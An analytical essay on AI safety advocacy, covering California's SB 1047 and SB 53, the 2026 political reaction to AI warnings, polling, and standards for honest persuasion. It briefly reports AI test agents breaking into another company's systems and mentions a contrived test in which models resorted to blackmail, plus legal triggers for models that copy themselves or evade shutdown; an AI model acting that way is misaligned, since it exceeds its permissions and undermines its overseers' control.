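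The change of government is another possible cause. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. The order's main requirement for frontier developers was to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Trump's voters mostly cared about other issues. But the change of government had some connection to money and to the argument over AI, because Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, citing technology policy.

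Some opponents have also attacked mild proposals as fiercely as strict ones. When Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering in October 2025, the company was asking for little more than transparency laws. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans passed that year would have blocked both mild and strict ones.

Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Trump's election doesn't easily explain why the mood also changed outside Washington. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, governments that had focused on safety at the previous two summits talked mostly about investment, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. These governments may have been following Washington, or they may have wanted the investment. If the backlash were general, it should have stopped the states too, but California, New York and Illinois all passed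 frontier AI laws after Trump took office.

Public opinion counts against the strongest version of Amodei's claim. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, a few months after the loudest warnings. It was still 50% in 2025, when Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ban on state laws also suggests little polarisation. Amodei's description fits the White House and social media better than it fits voters, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the public is very concerned about AI.

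Rhetoric and money may also combine to produce a backlash. The lines of attack that Johnston tracked existed long before they spiked in September 2026. An alarming statement gives opponents something to quote, and well-funded groups can spread it widely. If so, calmer advocates would give opponents less to quote, but opponents would still have the money and motive to look for more.

### What the two California bills can show

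The failure of SB 1047 and the passage of the milder SB 53 a year later are weak evidence that asking for less works. The legislature passed both bills, and the outcomes differed because one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first and signed the second. A lot had also changed between his two decisions.

SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. After vetoing that bill, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier AI, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 was based largely on that advice. The companies had also changed their stance, and trade groups rather than the largest developers did most of the public lobbying against SB 53. Trump had returned to office and Congress had tried to take away the states' power to act, which gave a Democratic governor a new reason to sign.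 Two bills are too few to show which of these changes mattered most.

The larger demand may even have helped the smaller one. Without SB 1047 there would have been no veto and probably no expert group. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and negotiators know that people who have just refused a large request are more likely to grant a smaller one. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked other students to volunteer two hours a week for at least two years, all of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. A 2021 replication found a smaller effect in the same direction. The experiment tested students rather than governors, and a year passed between Wiener's requests, but it shows why SB 1047's failure doesn't prove that the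 bill was a mistake.

SB 53, the cheaper bill, met less resistance than SB 1047, which is consistent with Amodei's claim. But opponents who object to costs would fight a cheaper bill less even if nobody had ever said anything sensational about AI.

### Before and after September 2026

The warnings that followed Coxon's resignation on September 8, 2026, are a better test because they came suddenly and Congress already had bills to revive. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry.

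At first the warnings seemed to speed up legislation. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that people who knew about the negotiations said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. But senators rarely write a bill in two days, so they had probably started after the break-in at Hugging Face or earlier.

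*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes how Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems. They wrote in a letter that the break-ins by AI agents had removed "lingering doubts". Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with Republican Nathaniel Moran to require a human-activated kill switch. Two other House members announced a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal framework.

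The effort to legislate then stalled. Trump called the fears a hoax, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 the chance to legislate before the midterms was "essentially shut". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill at the end of the month, and quoted Ted Cruz as saying he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement.

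| | Before the warnings | Afterwards | What else could explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate safety bill | No public text | Expected within days, then stalled | The break-ins; the recess and the election |
| FRONTIER Act | Would override state rules on audits, disclosure and incidents | Revised in November with stronger duties and room for stricter state laws | Democrats' victory in the midterms |
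| White House | Ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 | Called the fears a hoax, then arranged a voluntary accord | The campaign; pressure from the industry |
| Public attention to AI | Rising slowly | Rose more in a week than in the previous year | News coverage of the break-ins |

The last row comes from polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites. It measures how important people think AI is, not how they want to regulate it. Support for regulation was high both before and after. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed down. In a more recent Quinnipiac poll, 91% wanted the country to set safety guardrails, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The Quinnipiac question didn't mention any tradeoff, so the higher figure doesn't show that support grew, but these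 polls show little sign of a public backlash.

The warnings probably moved AI up Congress's agenda and made the president more hostile. There was no federal safety law before September and there still isn't one, though the congressional calendar could explain much of the delay. If Republicans had kept their majority in November, they might have treated the warnings as a partisan attack, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the election.

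The reaction to Amodei himself is easier to interpret. In September he asked for slower progress and tried to be measured about it. In October, Republican Senator Bernie Moreno accused him of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*. His careful tone did not protect him, although his demands were by then larger than in January. Tone does matter to some readers, and advocates could lose them even if no super PAC campaigned against regulation. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, considers anxiety about AI rational but calls the ten days of discussion after Coxon's resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

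### What other movements have found

A movement's most radical groups can help or hurt its moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found that radical groups helped moderate ones in the American civil rights movement, where donations to moderate organisations grew as others became more radical in the 1960s.

In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. The 2,772 participants read about two groups in either the animal rights or the climate movement, one of them moderate. The moderate group's description stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, and whether it had a radical agenda. When the other group used radical tactics, participants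 saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more.

A radical agenda did not have this effect in the experiments. The most radical groups working on AI mostly have radical aims but peaceful tactics. PauseAI, for example, wants to halt frontier training, but it campaigns with leaflets, petitions and lawful protests. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that a demand for a halt will either make a transparency law look moderate or do harm.

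A field study found a similar effect. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. Markus Ostarek, Simpson and two colleagues used YouGov to survey the same 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study, published in 2024, had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests, so other news that week might explain some of the 2.6-point rise. The study did not find that the protests had reduced support for climate policies.

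Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or vandalism, reduced public support for the movements that used them. So a radical group may lose support while making moderate groups with the same cause more popular.

Some evidence about radical demands comes from Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman's study of more than 40,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015. In those years, the writer Bill McKibben and his group 350.org were urging universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. As that demand spread, milder ideas that had been at the edge of the American debate, such as a carbon tax, gained attention and legitimacy, though the United States still has no national carbon tax. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the situation in AI, but it is also the weakest at showing cause, because much else changed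 in climate politics during those years.

All of these results depend on people being able to tell moderates from radicals. Opponents of AI regulation try to blur that distinction. Johnston describes a campaign to equate the idea that "AI should be regulated" with extremism. If it succeeds, people will view moderate advocates as they view radicals, and the moderates will not benefit from the contrast. The studies also measured the opinions of ordinary people, usually soon after they had read or heard something. Even when the public supports a bill, a committee chair may refuse to hold a vote on it.

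Moderates can draw the contrast with radicals themselves, as Amodei does when he criticises "doomerism" on one side and complacency on the other. This makes his own proposals look moderate. Mowshowitz objects that his criticism misrepresents the people who are more worried. Amodei may also be benefiting from the presence of the radicals he blames.

### When a weak law helps a strong one

Asking for too little is also risky, because legislators who have passed an AI safety law can tell voters that they have dealt with the problem, even if the law does very little. The White House accord of September 2026 shows how this might happen. According to Basu, Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord did not keep Congress from the issue for long, since members proposed stronger bills within two months,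 but an election had taken place in between and may have been the reason.

American history has examples of both outcomes. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mostly required honest labels. In 1937 a company sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. Federal inspectors could seize the bottles, but only on the technical ground that an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. The next year Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The 1906 law had provided the inspectors, and its absurd limits helped make the case for a stronger law, but that law took 32 years and a disaster to pass.

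The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, by contrast, let about 60,000 existing chemicals stay on the market without testing and made them very hard to restrict. In 1991 a court threw out most of the government's ban on asbestos, and Congress did not thoroughly revise the law until 2016. During those 40 years, having a law in place made the problem look solved to anyone who didn't study it closely.

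In the earlier illustration, the disclosure law removes 1% of the risk and required approval removes 30%. If advocates hold out for approval and have a 20% chance of getting it, they remove 6% of the risk on average. If they accept disclosure first and then have a probability *q* of getting approval, they remove an average of 1% × (1 − *q*) + 30% × *q*, which equals 6% when *q* is about 17%. So advocates should take the weak law unless it lowers the chance of the strong one by more than about 3 percentage points.

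In this example, the weak law's value depends almost entirely on whether it creates things a later law could use, such as trained officials, incident records and experienced evaluators. SB 53 provides for some of these, and the federal bills borrowed from it. A law with no agency to carry it out, or one that stops states from doing more, is more likely to end up like the chemicals act.

### Rules that get stricter when the evidence does

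Advocates can partly avoid this choice by writing the stronger duties into the first law and making them depend on evidence. Amodei leaves open how much evidence would justify going beyond limited rules. A law could set that threshold in advance, in several ways.

| Design | How it might work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the law | Outside approval becomes compulsory if evaluators find that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Legislators may choose the wrong sign, or companies may avoid looking for it |
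| Decision by an agency | Stricter duties begin when officials find a significant risk | Officials may act, or refuse to act, for political reasons |
| Expiry date | The law lapses after three years unless legislators renew or strengthen it | A deadlocked legislature could leave no law at all |
| Strict by default | Approval becomes compulsory in 2029 unless evaluators find it unnecessary | Companies may pay to prevent a danger that nobody has demonstrated |

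The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is the best precedent for starting with a modest limit and tightening it later. Countries first agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. But the treaty also required expert assessments at least every four years, and let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits for everyone without a new treaty. In 1990 countries agreed to phase those chemicals out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Instruments could measure the ozone layer directly and chemical companies were developing substitutes, advantages that AI regulators lack.

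An agency's decision is easier to undo. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endangered the public, which obliged it to regulate emissions from cars. In 2025, under Trump, the agency proposed withdrawing the finding. If an AI law depended on a similar finding, a president could weaken the law by having the agency withdraw the finding.

People more worried than Amodei object to waiting for evidence at all. Harlan Stewart of MIRI, quoted by Mowshowitz, accuses the AI industry of reversing the burden of proof, so that critics must show a project will destroy the world before a company changes course. He also thinks the industry defines evidence so narrowly that the only way to get any is to keep building. This objection is strongest if the first clear sign of danger could be the disaster itself, and weaker if smaller failures come first, as they did in the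 summer of 2026.

Companies also produce most of the evidence. If a bad test result means months of delay, a developer has a reason to run easier tests, and a model that recognises tests could pass them anyway. Independent evaluators with access to the company's records would do more to prevent easy testing than to catch a model that recognises tests.

Opponents worry that triggers only ever make rules stricter. A law could also include triggers that loosen them, such as one that ends the audit requirement if three years of independent checks find no serious attempts by models to evade control. Advocates who think disclosure could show that models aren't dangerous should be willing to accept this clause, though they would want evidence that the checks could detect such attempts.

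People would still argue about what the evidence means even if a law had a clear trigger. Suppose Congress had passed a law in January 2026 that imposed stricter duties once an AI agent broke into another company's systems without permission. OpenAI's agents would have triggered those duties in July. LeCun could still have blamed a badly designed sandbox. But Congress would have decided the consequences before anyone knew which company would be embarrassed, and he would have had to persuade it to change the law.

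## How advocates can make their case to voters and legislators

A law that gets stricter as the evidence gets stronger still needs a majority to pass it, and advocates already seem to have one in opinion polls. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

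Poll results depend heavily on how pollsters word their questions. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% called the pace about right, and 16% were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. Almost nobody was unsure in the AP-NORC poll, so some of the 27% who chose "about right" in that poll may have had no opinion.

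Polls on regulation find similar majorities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Democratic-leaning polling project Navigator Research, reports that in October 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stronger rules, asked about something closer to a real bill, and 68% supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release, according to Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

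The table shows the answers by party, along with those from a YouGov poll completed on June 1 (YouGov, 2026). The party figures for AP-NORC come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
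| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Navigator Research | Wants more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| AI Policy Institute | Supports formal review before release | 76% | 64% | 12 points |

Most Republicans agreed with every statement, but their agreement on the pace of AI was 12 points lower in the AP-NORC poll than in YouGov's. The AP-NORC poll began ten days after Trump called fears of AI a hoax, and he may have changed some minds. However, pollsters who use different samples and answer choices often differ by several points, so confirming a change would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

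The finding that 8 in 10 people want human control is weaker evidence for a safety law than it looks. Hardly anyone would call human control unimportant, and the question mentioned no trade-offs. People may also mean different things by "human control". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* to the AP's reporters, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Navigator grouped AI threatening humanity with cyberattacks, scams and dangerous weapons in a single answer. That answer was a top-two concern for 44% of respondents, but the poll doesn't show how many of them had loss of control in mind.

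Some pollsters ask voters about trade-offs. In December 2025, Fox News found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from a firm that works mainly for Democrats, reports that most voters in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These answers suggest that the China argument is less popular with voters than with politicians, though losing the lead is more abstract than paying a higher bill. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that in a Politico poll, 37% supported a new data centre in their area, but only 23% did if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill. Advocates who cite the 68% for formal review should expect some of that support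 to disappear once opponents tell voters what it would cost.

People can also want regulation without trusting the regulator. The Next Web reports that Pew found 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. When Navigator let people pick three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. So a bill that relies on outside evaluators may be easier to defend than one that relies on officials, provided advocates can say who pays the evaluators.

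### Broad agreement, low priority

Legislators can safely ignore what a majority wants on an issue if those people vote based on other issues. In Navigator's October poll, 21% put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, while 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities in Gallup's polling. When NBC News asked for the single most important issue facing the country, 3% named AI data centres, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

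Yet *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The two results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but only one the most important.

Suppose 3% of a congressional district's 300,000 voters, or 9,000 people, would vote on AI safety alone. If they favour regulation by two to one, a member who supports a safety bill gains 6,000 votes and loses 3,000. That is a net gain of 1% of the vote, which matters only in a very close race. The other voters who tell pollsters they want regulation won't base their vote on it, so she is free to listen to whoever comes to her office.

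Voters' priorities can change quickly. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) found that in the spring of 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. The share of Americans who ranked AI among their top five issues in Navigator's polling rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. Staffers who formed their view in April may be underestimating how much AI matters to voters.

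### What the data-centre votes measured

The local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 are the strongest sign that some voters will act on their dislike of AI. Ohio held 21 of the 41 measures. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives and that 77% of voters voted against data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan campaign that backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

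These votes show that residents can beat a rich industry without either party's help, but they are very weak evidence that voters want AI safety laws. Most of the measures proposed bans, moratoriums or zoning restrictions, and supporters talked about utility bills, pollution and local control over development. A data centre that streamed films would raise the same objections. Someone who votes against a data centre in her town may not object to a company training the same AI model in the next county. The towns were also not a random sample, because people start petitions after a developer arrives in their town or a neighbouring one.

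The national results are just as hard to convert into support for a bill. In a Gallup poll, 7 in 10 Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed (Jones, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 2026). Most Republican voters were opposed too, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Reason notes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. One possible explanation is that Republican candidates had also turned against data centres, so the issue did not set Democrats apart.

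The issue may not stay bipartisan. An exit poll commissioned by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Democratic strategists will want to use that advantage. Safety advocates who help them may gain energy and volunteers but lose some of the Republican votes they need to reach 60 in the Senate.

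### Which messages persuade

Researchers have tested many more messages about climate and health than about AI, and the AI experiments tend to measure worry or attention. Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, but worried people may still oppose a particular bill.

In a study published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Some legislators received a story about a person AI had harmed, some received expert information, and the rest received general information about the think tank. The researchers then tracked who clicked on the links. Both the story and the expert information drew more clicks than the general information, by about the same amount. Advocates therefore don't have to choose stories over evidence to get a legislator's attention, though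 a click doesn't mean the legislator will vote their way.

Fear persuades people, at least in the short run. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 people, mostly from studies of health messages. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the people who did not. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. For AI, this suggests describing what a bill would require as well as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

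Who delivers the message also matters. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran online advertisements about climate change for a month in two competitive congressional districts, using speakers whom conservatives might trust, including a retired Air Force general and an evangelical climate scientist. In surveys of 1,600 people, the campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, harmful and human-caused by several percentage points. A retired general might also help advocates of AI safety, though the effect may not be as large, and AI researchers agree with one another far less than climate scientists do.

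Trump's hostility is a serious obstacle, but probably a smaller one than many advocates fear. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand showed 4,531 American partisans arguments on 24 policy issues, sometimes adding that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed. The leader's position often moved people more than the argument did, but the argument was about as persuasive whether or not they were told of his disagreement. If that holds for AI, a good argument will still move Republican voters towards a safety law, even if Trump's opposition moves them away by as much or more. A Republican officeholder who supports the law could offset some of Trump's influence.

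### Allies with other worries

More people worry about jobs and electricity bills than about AI systems escaping human control, so advocates have reason to look for allies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to cut jobs. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026) found that the share of workers who fear that technology will make their own job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

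Child-safety groups have already helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws. In 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise over the ban, partly because she thought the compromise would leave children exposed, and the Senate then removed the ban. The alliance held because a single clause threatened the laws every group cared about. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act spared states' child-safety laws but not their audit rules, so a children's group could have accepted that bill and left the alliance.

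To keep a children's group as an ally, safety advocates might have to put child protection in their bill and refuse any deal that drops it. They would give up a narrow bill that is easy to defend, and the children's group would risk its popular proposal failing because of an unpopular audit clause.

Allying with unions is a harder choice. A union may want limits on replacing workers, which would impose costs on thousands of employers who have nothing to do with frontier models. Advocates who agree to such limits can no longer say that their law affects only a few very large companies. The union would also be using its time and political favours on a danger that its members rank below next year's wages.

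People who campaign against data centres could be advocates' largest group of allies, but also the least reliable. If a developer pays for its own power plant and lowers the town's taxes, many of them will have what they wanted, and the models will be no safer. Allying with them also risks losing people who like AI. In Navigator's poll, 57% of those who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation of it, but they may not want to join a coalition whose signs say to keep AI out.

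Advocates can reduce these problems by limiting an alliance to one shared demand, such as opposing a federal ceiling on state laws, and saying openly where the partners disagree. Telling a town that a frontier safety law will lower its electricity bills would be worse, because that claim is false.

### Standards for democratic persuasion

The experiments can't show what advocates ought to say, because some messages work by misleading people. Voters need to be able to judge a law for themselves, and an advocate who wins by hiding the weak parts of the case keeps them from doing so. The standards below would apply equally well to opponents.

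Advocates should state how uncertain they are, preferably in numbers. An advocate can give both the worried and the sceptical forecasters' estimates of the risk, say which she finds more convincing, and explain how high the risk must be for her bill to be worth its cost. This needn't hurt her credibility much. In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings about uncertainty reduced it more.

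Advocates should disclose their funding before anyone asks. Money from Anthropic or its early investors doesn't make an argument wrong, but a legislator who learns about it from an opponent will wonder what else the advocate left out.

Answering an opponent's best argument is both fair and effective. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 review of about a hundred studies found that messages which raised and rebutted an objection were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while those that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive. Honesty is harder when the objection has no good answer. For example, nobody knows whether published safety frameworks prevent any harm. An advocate should admit this, even though it may lose a vote.

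Fear is persuasive, so advocates also give up some influence when they keep to the standard against frightening people beyond the evidence. An advocate may say that OpenAI's agents broke into another company, but not that they were trying to survive or that the next ones will kill people, because nobody has shown either. If she believes that catastrophe is likely, she can say so, as long as she presents it as her judgement.

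Finally, advocates should accept votes that go against them. This is hardest for someone who thinks the risk of human extinction is above 10%, since a lost vote could seem to doom everyone. But she might be wrong, and if she could ignore a vote, so could opponents who think regulation will hand the world to an authoritarian China. Then nobody's votes would count. Advocates can still try again after a defeat, as Scott Wiener did when he wrote another bill after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

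### Giving doubters a part in the decision

People who expect to pay for a law may accept it more readily if they helped to shape it. Public hearings are the usual way to include them, but attendees are often unrepresentative. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that only 15% of commenters supported new housing, although more than half of voters in the same towns had supported affordable housing in a statewide referendum. At a hearing on an AI bill, developers' lobbyists and committed safety advocates will fill most of the seats. A committee could reserve time for companies just above and just below the bill's thresholds, because they know most about what the bill would cost them.

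In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts on different sides and then make recommendations. If an assembly of 100 people matched the AP-NORC poll, about 64 members would think AI was developing too fast and about 35 would think its pace was right or too slow. Doubters would therefore be represented without needing a lobby. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and the next year 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban.

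Assemblies can also disappoint people when governments don't adopt their proposals. In 2020, a French assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them. Members of an assembly on AI would also depend on experts to explain the subject, and the organisers would choose those experts. Opponents of regulation would have reason to trust the result only if they had helped to choose the experts.

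An expiry clause gives doubters a second chance to win the argument, but its value depends on whether legislators take the renewal vote seriously. The Patriot Act, which expanded American surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, included 16 provisions due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent. Congress let the federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expire in 2004. A review by supporters and opponents, published six months before the vote, would make it harder for legislators to renew an AI law without scrutiny. It would help to agree in advance on what the review should measure, such as the number of serious incidents and the hours developers spent on compliance.

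### A reply to a sceptical legislator

Suppose a state legislator tells an advocate that AI escaping human control is science fiction and that the bill will hurt start-ups in her district. The bill copies SB 53's thresholds, but it also makes large developers report any loss of control, even a harmless one, and it expires after four years. A poor reply might go like this:

> "The people who invented AI say it could wipe us out, and 96% of AI models resort to blackmail. Nine in ten voters want guardrails. The only people against this bill are billionaires who care more about profit than about your children. It won't cost start-ups a penny. If you vote no and something terrible happens, your voters will remember."

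A better one would be longer and less exciting:

> "You may be right that AI never gets out of control the way it does in films. Good forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 0.1%, and some specialists put it at 20%. I'm closer to the specialists, but I can't prove it. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. They hurt nobody, and they were running without many of the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. This bill wouldn't have stopped them, but it would make a company tell the state when something like that happens. Most of the bill applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company would have to publish a short report if it trained an extremely large model, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Is there a company in your district that you're worried about? I'd like to go through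 the definitions with its founders, and if the bill covers them by mistake, we'll ask the sponsor to change it. If four years of reports turn up nothing, I'd understand your letting the law lapse. You should also know that part of my salary comes from a foundation whose main donor invested early in Anthropic."

The poor reply begins by appealing to the authority of eminent scientists, which the legislator can easily counter by citing LeCun, who is as eminent as those who disagree with him. The better reply admits what nobody can prove, then describes an event that she can check. It also includes the facts that make the event less alarming, since an opponent will mention them anyway.

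The poor reply's 96% claim is frightening and wrong. The figure was the highest rate for any one model in a contrived test, but the reply presents it as a share of all models. If the legislator's aide looks this up, she may doubt everything else the advocate said. The claim about voters comes from a poll that mentioned no tradeoff, and a politician who has just run for office knows that her voters care more about prices.

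When motives come up, advocates do better to disclose their own than to accuse opponents of greed. That accusation invites legislators to ask about the advocates' own donors, some of whom are billionaires too, and it is unfair to opponents who have no commercial interest in the outcome.

"It won't cost start-ups a penny" is false, since a few might have to publish a report. The better reply mentions this exception and then asks a question. The legislator may know of a company the bill's drafters never considered, and finding it would improve the bill. The threat at the end of the poor reply gives her no new reason to think the bill is good and makes changing her mind look like surrender. The expiry date lets her vote yes while keeping her doubts.

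The better reply is also risky, because an opponent could quote "This bill wouldn't have stopped them" in an advertisement. The advocate can't prevent that, but a legislator who has already heard about the bill's weakness from a supporter is less likely to feel deceived when someone else brings it up.

### Whether money and fear win anyway

A campaigner might object that this is naive, because opponents of regulation have millions of dollars and a simple story about China, and an advocate who keeps listing her own uncertainties will lose to them.

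The evidence on advertising is more encouraging. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed people's opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, letters and other campaign contact, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found some effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. AI groups seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The two main networks put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge, and then mostly avoided contested general elections.

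Money has a greater effect on who gets a hearing. In another experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local supporters. Some offices learned that the attendees were donors, and others learned only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the office expected donors. A careful argument can therefore fail because only a junior aide heard it. Better wording won't fix that, but advocates who haven't donated can still reach a member by bringing a hundred constituents to a town meeting, where she has to listen to them.

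Appeals to fear are harder to dismiss, since they work on average and opponents can use them too. But most experiments measure their effect within minutes or days, and a frontier AI bill can take two years to pass. Warnings of imminent disaster may help a bill at first and hurt it later if the disaster hasn't come. Nobody has tested this for AI. Researchers could give legislators' offices either a cautious or an alarming briefing on the same bill and compare how the members vote a year later.
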